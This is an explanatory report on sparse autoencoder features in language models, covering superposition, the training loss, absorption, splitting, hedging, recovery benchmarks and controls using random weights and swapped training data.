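# Sparse autoencoder features in language models: where they come from and whether they are causally central

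## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would make it causally central?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers call these patterns features, and many can be described in plain words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives examples from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. One feature favours the words "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and another favours "trust" and "distrust".

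Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by working out how its parts compute it. The method drew wide attention in October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a one-layer language model. Within a year Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

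A good description of when a feature is active does not establish whether the model uses it. Much of the argument about SAEs is over whether models use these features, and following it requires some understanding of what a feature is.

### The residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. A stack of layers then updates the lists. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units, the neurons, works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes a new list and adds it to the old one:

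activation after layer n = activation after layer n − 1 + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns this total into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

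Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the consequences of this design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total until some later part cancels it, so a head in layer 20 can use what layer 3 added without relying on the sixteen layers in between. The stream is also crowded, since halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions (the entries in the list) by about a hundred to one.

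Every part of the model takes dot products between the stream's activation and a set of fixed directions, which is called reading. It then adds its result to the stream along another set of directions, which is called writing. A direction here is a list of numbers with as many entries as the activation, scaled to length one, and the dot product measures how much of that direction the activation contains.

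The model's architecture gives no particular meaning to the individual entries of the residual stream. If we rotated every activation, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, every entry would change but the model's output would stay the same. So researchers who want to know what information the stream holds have little reason to inspect individual entries, and look for directions instead.

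A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which singles out neurons as units, but one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. For example, a neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its standard form. Suppose a model could use far more quantities than its activations have dimensions, such as whether the text is in French, whether a bracket is open, or whether the last word names a city. These quantities are called underlying features, and the model is thought to compute with them. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another,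 but for vastly more at nearly right angles. If few of the features apply to any one token, the model can give each its own direction and tolerate a little interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress a list x of feature values into a shorter list h = Wx and then recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a matrix, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features were always present. When most features were absent most of the time, it stored more than two, at oblique angles. The ReLU was essential because, together with a negative offset, it removes small false signals. A purely linear version kept only the most important features,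 however rare they were.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carried over from toy networks to real ones. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, as Bricken and colleagues argued with an example. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts the right token there and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though the model has no superposition.

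Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition. They trained an SAE on a layer, calculated each feature's share of the total activity, converted the entropy of those shares into an effective number of features, and divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, the result had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. In networks that had learned small algorithmic tasks, it was one or below, which means no superposition. For a real language model, the estimate can be no more accurate than the SAE used to compute it.

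### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

The SAE is meant to undo the packing. It has a dictionary of m features, where m exceeds the number of dimensions, often by a large factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction d of length one, which the feature adds to the reconstruction.

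Given an activation x, the encoder first computes a raw score for every feature:

aᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

Here b is an offset common to all features and cᵢ is an offset for feature i. A nonlinearity then turns the raw scores into strengths fᵢ, most of them zero. ReLU keeps every positive score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and drops the rest. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. Finally the decoder adds up the active features:

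x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Whatever x̂ misses, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. In the original design, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is a sparsity penalty on feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. Penalising the number of active features, whose average over tokens is the SAE's L0, would be more natural, but Barez and colleagues explain that this count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The decoder directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. TopK sets the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty on strengths.

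To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the activation is (3.5, 4, 2) and the dictionary has five directions. For simplicity, each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and all offsets are zero.

| Direction | Coordinates | Raw score | After ReLU | After TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
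| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK, the decoder returns 5.3 × A + 2 × B = (3.18, 4.24, 2), which misses the target by (0.32, −0.24, 0), a squared error of 0.16. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result. Plain ReLU also keeps C and reconstructs the activation exactly. But with λ = 1, the loss is 0 + 7.7 = 7.7 with C and 0.16 + 7.3 = 7.46 without it, so training favours dropping C. Understating A and B, at 4.8 and 1.5, lowers the loss further, to 6.96. This shrinkage effect is a known defect of the original penalty and one reason for the move to TopK and JumpReLU.

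The same five directions show the cross-talk. An activation containing only E at strength 1 gives B a raw score of 0.8, even though B is absent. Tilting B's encoder direction to (0, 4/3, 1) removes this false score, but the tilted direction now responds to A. Five directions in three dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, so the scheme depends on few features being active at once and on the SAE being able to learn encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions. Liu and Deng therefore treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that reads from the stream and one that writes to it.

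The loss contains only the activation and its reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that because training never uses a feature's effect on the model's output, that effect can later serve as an independent check. But the loss would be the same if the rest of the model ignored the feature. Training can also divide cases between features in odd ways. In feature absorption, for example, a more specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one.

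### Interpretable, influential, widely read

A feature can be interpretable, changing it can change the model's output, and many later parts of the model can read it. Each of these can be true without the others, but people often conflate them.

A feature is interpretable if a description fits the text on which it is active. Researchers usually get the description by collecting the passages that activate the feature most and asking a person or another language model what they share. Liu and Deng instead used only the model's weights to test whether a feature points at a coherent cluster of vocabulary tokens. About 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. They set the pass mark at the median of a chosen layer, so the percentages depend on that choice. A feature that fails may still affect the model's computation, for example by changing which earlier tokens an attention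 head attends to.

Researchers test whether a feature changes the output by intervening on it. Ablation removes the feature from an activation and records what changes. Steering adds or scales the feature's direction to push the output a certain way. In the small case above, ablating A means subtracting 5.3 × A, which leaves (0.32, −0.24, 2). The size of the resulting change in the output is the feature's causal influence. Attribution, an estimate from gradients that takes less compute, often replaces a full ablation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compare the reconstruction with and without the feature, because comparing against the original activation would count the SAE's whole reconstruction error as part of that one feature's effect.

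A clear label is a poor guide to a feature's causal influence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green", with similar example passages and similar top output tokens. When the model is asked about the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changes the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second has no effect. But when the model is asked for the hex code for green, inhibiting the second changes the answer to the code for blue. The two features connect to different sets of later features, one about naming colours and the other about hex codes.

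Both "green" features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE takes in an activation and reproduces it, whereas a transcoder takes in the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a version that lets each feature contribute to all later MLP outputs. With attention patterns frozen, the direct links between its features are linear, and researchers can calculate them.

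The simplest features are active on a single word and its variants, so their labels are not in doubt. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted such features layer by layer across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, the deletion lowered the model's logit for that word by a statistically significant amount. But with one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the deletion had very little consequence, because the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time. A feature's influence can also be large but inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues found that few features shift the logits in the same direction across contexts.

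A direction's downstream connectivity describes which later parts of the model read it, how many do, and how strongly. In the earlier ablation of A, a later neuron that reads along (0, 0, 1) receives 2 both before and after the ablation. A neuron that reads along (0, 1, 0) receives 4 before and −0.24 after, so only this second neuron reads A. Since the reading directions are in the model's weights, researchers can look for readers without running any text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models this way. The map covers the models' own heads and neurons, but SAE features could be scored the same way. It shows which connections the weights allow, and a model may use few of them on a particular text.

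So many later components can read a feature that has little influence on the output, if its effects cancel or other features compensate when it is removed. A feature in the last layer can move a logit a long way even though almost nothing follows it except the unembedding matrix. Cho and colleagues saw some of this in their deletions, which disrupted the following layers when made early in the model and changed the output directly when made late.

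In this report, a feature or any other direction is "causally central" if it has large causal influence and broad downstream connectivity compared with other directions of the same size. The term is shorthand coined here, as the literature has no settled name for a feature with both properties. Any big enough push on an activation will change the output, so a raw effect means little until it is compared with the effect of an equally big push in a random direction. Directions for comparison can also come from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a chosen concept. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other also gives a probe direction. The definition doesn't require interpretability, so a causally central direction might have no description that a person would recognise.

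### Are features the atoms of the model's computation?

Much SAE work rests on the bolder idea that features are the basic units of the model's computation, so that a long enough list of them would describe the model completely. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions in the model's activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts do, from a strong version, in which all concepts do and every activation is approximately a sum of such features. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version. Simple classifiers find concepts along directions, steering along a single direction changes behaviour, and SAEs keep finding directions that people can interpret and steer with.

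The main objection is that none of this supports the strong version. An SAE can only return directions, and many of them will look sensible even if the model also computes in other ways. Some of the model's computation is known to fit directions badly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) cites work showing that transformers organise some computation along circles and helices. A circle suits a quantity that repeats, such as the day of the week. An SAE could cover that circle with a dozen directions, each active on its own arc and with a reasonable label, even though the model computes with the angle.

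Combinations cause a similar problem. If a model stores four animals and five actions along nine directions, a large enough dictionary may instead have a separate feature for each of the twenty animal-action pairs. Barez and colleagues also note a more radical view, that a feature need not be stored at all and may emerge from how circuits interact. Similarly, a fluent speaker can follow a grammar rule they have never put into words, and a list of their explicit beliefs would not include it.

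*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the view that activations are made of atomic features. Its central theorem concerns activations that are sums of features, each accessible from the activation. Under a natural formalisation of accessibility, only one such decomposition exists. To reconcile this with the fact that SAEs of different sizes learn different features, the paper proposes that a larger SAE recovers more of the same atoms, starting with the most prevalent. The theory's predictions conflict with the common view that SAE features are unstable and simply get finer as the dictionary grows.

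That makes the strong hypothesis easier to test. But the theorem assumes that activations are sums of atoms, so it cannot establish that activations in language models have that form. The paper concedes that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. Even a unique list of atoms would only describe what an activation contains. It would not show that the atoms are causally central, because later layers may use some of them heavily and others hardly at all.

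## How does training decide which directions become features?

A direction enters the dictionary if giving it a feature lowers the training loss. For the original loss, the saving is easy to work out. Take an underlying feature that is present at strength s on a fraction p of tokens, along a direction at right angles to everything else in the dictionary. Without an SAE feature for it, the reconstruction misses s² on each of those tokens. With one, the SAE does best to report a strength of s − λ/2 (this is shrinkage again), and the remaining error and the penalty together come to λs − λ²/4. The average loss therefore falls by

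p(s − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, learning a direction present at strength 2 on 10% of tokens reduces the average loss by 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225. Learning a direction present at strength 6 on 0.1% of tokens reduces it by 0.001 × 5.5² = 0.030. Learning a direction whose strength never exceeds 0.5 doesn't reduce the loss, however common the direction is. TopK has no λ, but its reconstruction error gives a similar ranking, by p × s², where p is the fraction of tokens on which the direction is present and s is its strength.

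The loss favours directions that occur often and carry a lot of variance. Suppose the rare direction decides whether the model answers yes or no, and no later layer uses the common one. Learning the common direction still reduces the loss more than seven times as much, so a dictionary with room for one more feature learns the common one. Some researchers have added downstream effects to the loss to change this, and a later section covers the results.

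The formula assumes that underlying features are at right angles and occur independently. Features in language violate these assumptions, so the loss can favour directions that match no single underlying feature.

### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Since every dog is an animal, the activation is (1, 1) on the 5% of tokens where the text is about a dog. On another 20%, the text is about some other animal and the activation is (1, 0). An SAE with two features can reconstruct these activations perfectly in at least two ways.

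| | Separate features | "Animal" absorbed into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | animal (1, 0), dog (0, 1) | animal (1, 0), dog (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on another animal | animal at 1 | animal at 1 |
| Active on a dog | animal at 1, dog at 1 | dog at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction of a dog token | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Penalty on a dog token, in units of λ | 2 | 1.41 |

When the "dog" feature absorbs "animal", only one feature is active on dog tokens instead of two, and the penalty is lower. The penalty is the total distance travelled along decoder directions to reach the activation, and the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. To keep "animal" inactive on dogs, the SAE only has to learn the encoder direction (1, −1), with "animal" as the first coordinate and "dog" as the second. This direction gives a score of 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs.

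Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that, in a case like this one, the loss falls steadily as absorption goes from none to full. Their proof lets the absorbing decoder direction grow longer, which reduces the penalty from 2 to 1. If decoder directions have fixed length, the penalty still falls steadily, but only to 1.41. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. When they made the broader feature accompany the narrower one only 95% of the time, the SAE's broad feature dropped from strength 1 to 0.67 on tokens that had both.

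The researchers then found absorption in an SAE for a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word is active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong on that token, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the probe direction from the feature before ablating it.

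Absorption can mislead causal tests of SAE features. Someone who ablated the "starts with S" feature on "short" would see no change, since it was already off, and might conclude that the model was not using the spelling there. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts a case only if one absorbing feature dominates and the main feature is completely off, so it probably undercounts.

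Better training can't avoid this, at least for the original loss, as Dorrell (2026) showed in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. Dorrell derived a condition that every pair of features must meet if the dictionary is at a minimum. For features i and j, the condition uses the tokens on which i is off. On each of these tokens, j's strength is divided by its average over all tokens, and then 1 is subtracted. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie between the smallest and largest of the resulting numbers.

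If "dog" could appear without "animal", at strength 1 on 5% of tokens, then the numbers on tokens where "animal" is off would run from −1 (no dog) to 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 (dog), and any cosine between the two features would be allowed. But if "dog" is active only when "animal" is, every number on those tokens is −1, and the cosine would have to be 1, which would make the two features identical. So a broad feature and a narrower one nested inside it can't both remain. Absorption restores the range because "dog" is then active on tokens where "animal" is off.

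Dorrell checked a public SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 features on the kind of web text it was trained on. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words in English text was active on so much of French Wikipedia that it was active everywhere another feature was. The theory covers an idealised SAE whose encoder can assign any feature strengths, but this test suggests that real SAEs come close to it on their own training data.

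### Splitting

A wider dictionary leaves room for more shortcuts of this kind. Bricken and colleagues saw a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, become several in a larger dictionary, covering digits, letters and ASCII characters within base64. This is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a mild case in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature is active on tokens starting with a lowercase l and another on tokens starting with a capital L. They regard such splits as harmless because a researcher can easily find both halves. Absorption is worse because the broad feature seems to cover every case but is inactive on some of them.

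The loss encourages both feature splitting and absorption. If an "animal" feature splits into "dog", "cat", "horse" and so on, only one feature is active on each animal token, which keeps the sparsity penalty low. In Dorrell's account, absorption is the same process, except that one feature remains for animals that don't have their own.

Whenever two features are active on a token, a spare feature pointing at that activation could reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. So in the best very wide dictionary, features split until every ray of data from the offset b has its own feature. If no two tokens share a ray, that can mean one feature per token. The only limit is the threshold from the start of this section, because a new feature can't help once every token's reconstruction error is shorter than λ/2.

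In Dorrell's limit, the loss favours whole combinations over atoms. This is a problem for *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which predicts that larger SAEs will recover more of the same atoms. But SAEs in practice are far from this limit, since they typically have thousands or millions of features and train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Only experiments can show how far a real SAE has moved towards it.

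The ray argument also explains why some features in SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, active on 10–50% of tokens, come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Dorrell worked out the best SAE for a single varying quantity. It uses one feature if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, and otherwise two, pointing in opposite directions from the median. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths, so each pair represents one quantity, split in two because strengths can't be negative.

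### Too few features, or too few active

A dictionary that is too narrow causes a different error. If the animal example has only one feature and it points along "animal", it misses the dog part of 5% of tokens, and the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting the feature to (0.97, 0.23) reconstructs the other animals slightly less accurately and the dogs much more accurately, which lowers the error to 0.038. The loss is therefore lower for a feature that is mostly "animal" with some "dog" mixed in.

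Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained one-feature SAEs at these same frequencies and found a mixture of about this size, with the narrow component a quarter as large as the broad one. They call this effect hedging. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't remove it here, because the mixed feature is active on the same tokens as a pure one would be. If the two underlying features tend not to occur together, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the missing one. A strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing when the features are only weakly correlated.

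One test for hedging in language models added 64 new features to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and then continued training. If an old feature's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should shift along the new features' directions more than along random ones. In one case, an old feature for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link stylesheets to web pages, lost a component to a new feature for stylesheets. Hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 features to 65,536, but every SAE still showed some.

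So widening the dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption. Nested dictionaries, which a later section discusses, do the opposite, and no width removes both.

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is wide enough but too few of its features may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 orthogonal underlying features in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and on average 11 were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, it recovered many and mixed the rest. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture.

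The researchers then built an SAE by hand from the true directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed features, so at that L0 the loss is lower for the wrong dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss. In a smaller example, they started an SAE at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away.

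This undermines the standard practice of plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the SAE design with the lower curve. A perfect SAE would do worse on that comparison. It also matters for steering. A mixed "French poetry" feature might include a negative "Harry Potter" component because the two rarely occur together, and adding the feature to an activation would then shift it along both directions.

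Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether one exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how much the decoder directions overlap, reasoning that directions that mix features share components. In the artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a handful of SAE features also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. But in one Gemma layer, overlap barely changed above 200, so the method is better at showing that an L0 is too low than at finding the right one.

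### When can dictionary learning find the true directions?

Sparse dictionary learning is older than language models, and mathematicians have proved several results about when it can succeed. Most of these results assume that the data are sums of a few fixed directions, and that few enough are active at once given how much the directions overlap. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two directions. Donoho and Elad (2003) proved that a sparse description of an activation is unique if it uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) directions, which means at most five when μ = 0.1. Their theorem assumes the directions are already known. For learning the directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a weaker guarantee by Wu and Yu (2018), which allows a number of active directions proportional to 1/μ², or on the order of a hundred when μ = 0.1. It establishes only that the true dictionary is a local minimum,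 so training may still settle in another one.

Proofs about SAEs have similar conditions. Dorrell reports a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover the true features when those features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. Tang and colleagues proved that, with enough sparsity, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the loss.

Dorrell's own condition needs no assumption about how the data arose, and it gives a practical idea of which features survive. Features survive if the others can still take their full range of values when any one of them is off. Mutually exclusive categories also survive if their directions are at right angles. At other angles they are sure to survive only if at least half of all tokens belong to none of the categories.

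Language-model activations could break nearly all of these requirements. Some quantities lie on circles, so they are not sums of fixed directions. Words and concepts form many hierarchies, which Dorrell's condition rules out, and most concepts are correlated with others. Some features are active on a large share of tokens. The number of underlying features is unknown, but even very wide SAEs seem to miss some, so dictionaries are probably too narrow. Feature frequencies are also very uneven, which matters a great deal, and none of these guarantees directly covers that.

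### A test with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed several of these obstacles in a test reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the underlying features. About 20 were present at a time, each independently of the others, so there were no hierarchies or correlations. Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, which ruled out errors from the wrong width or L0.

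They compared four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries). In the more realistic version of the test, the most common underlying feature appeared on about one token in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. An underlying feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8. TopK recovered 43% of the underlying features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%.

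Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were frequent ones. With frequencies spread in this way, the most common 9% of underlying features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, so an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct most of the data. Recovering only 9% of the features is also a little less bad than it sounds, since the missing ones are mostly rare. But a rare feature may matter a great deal on the few tokens where it occurs, and the saving p(s − λ/2)² from learning it is tiny because p is small.

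Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which all the features were equally common. In that version, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200. The likely reason is that 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for some 12% of its squared length. Nineteen more, chosen to fit what is left over, can account for most of the rest. Many wrong dictionaries therefore reconstruct the data tolerably well, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right one.

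TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features in this version, so the other designs missed features that could be recovered from the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every token leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to settle on. The result also shows that the classical guarantees are conservative. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.5, so Donoho and Elad's theorem guarantees recovery only when one direction is active at a time, and here 20 were.

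TopK also did best on another benchmark with correlated features. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between an underlying feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other three, though all four explained 77–90% of the variance. It is doubtful that this advantage carries over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs did not have a clearer lead than other designs over dictionaries held at or near random directions. The next section covers that comparison.

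The test defines recovery only by decoder direction, so a feature can count as recovered even if it activates on the wrong tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same token, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. The absorbed "animal" feature is a milder case. It would count as recovered because its decoder direction is exactly right, but it never activates on dogs.

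## Do the features come from the model, the data or the training run?

The loss shapes which directions an SAE learns from a given set of activations, but it doesn't explain where the structure in those activations came from. A feature might reflect something the model learned, or a regularity in the text that any network would pass along. It might also be a product of the SAE's random initialization. To separate these sources, researchers scramble the model's weights, swap the text, or retrain the SAE from a new random seed, while holding the other two fixed.

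### Models with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find features a person could describe in a transformer with random weights. We might expect them to find few, because such a model has learned nothing. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of both versions. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other passages.

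In the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest models, they were more accurate for the trained version, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer model.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The descriptions then did little better than guessing. In a model with random weights, the token "cat" always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a "cat" feature even though the model has learned nothing about cats.

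Simple algebra shows why random layers don't destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero quantities and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse quantities along new directions. The nonlinear parts of a network complicate this, but in toy experiments a random MLP made some inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or add to it.

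The trained and random models did differ in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Training therefore seems necessary for the more abstract features but not for single-token ones.

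Single-word features can still matter in a trained model, as Cho and colleagues' deletion experiments showed. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score can't establish that an SAE has found learned computation.

### Dictionaries held near random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained three versions, each with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at random values and the SAE learns only when to use each one. With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random and the SAE learns thresholds and decoder directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

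The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five features most related to a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing feature strengths can, for example, make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

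| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability and the trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The descriptions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

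An SAE can do well on the usual scores with its directions held near random, so these scores are not enough to validate a dictionary. Trained dictionaries may still be better than random ones, and some of the near-ties are less close than they look.

The causal-editing score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first and succeed at the second. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. In layer 19 the trained SAE scored just 0.51 and the restricted ones 0.49–0.51, so the tie in that layer gives almost no information about the dictionaries.

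The soft-frozen SAE is a more serious challenge, since it matched the trained one on editing at layer 12. But its features can still contain a great deal that they learned. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which caps the cosine with a new target at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

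Trained SAEs beat restricted ones by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. With only three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant advantage in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well. Training improves SAEs, but often by a small margin on these tests.

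Korznikov and colleagues suspect that much of SAE training is "lazy", meaning that the loss falls mainly because the SAE learns when to use each direction, while the directions themselves barely move. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 80% after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and it ended at 86%. If this is typical, SAEs with different random initializations should end up with different dictionaries.

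### The training text

An SAE can only learn from what the model does on the text it is given. The 2024 interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gave an early demonstration using the refusal direction, a single direction in the residual stream on which a chat model's refusals largely depend. The researchers trained SAEs on activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using either the Pile, a general text corpus, or chat data. The SAE trained on the Pile couldn't rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most refusal-related feature was worse for steering than the direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better and had more useful features for steering.

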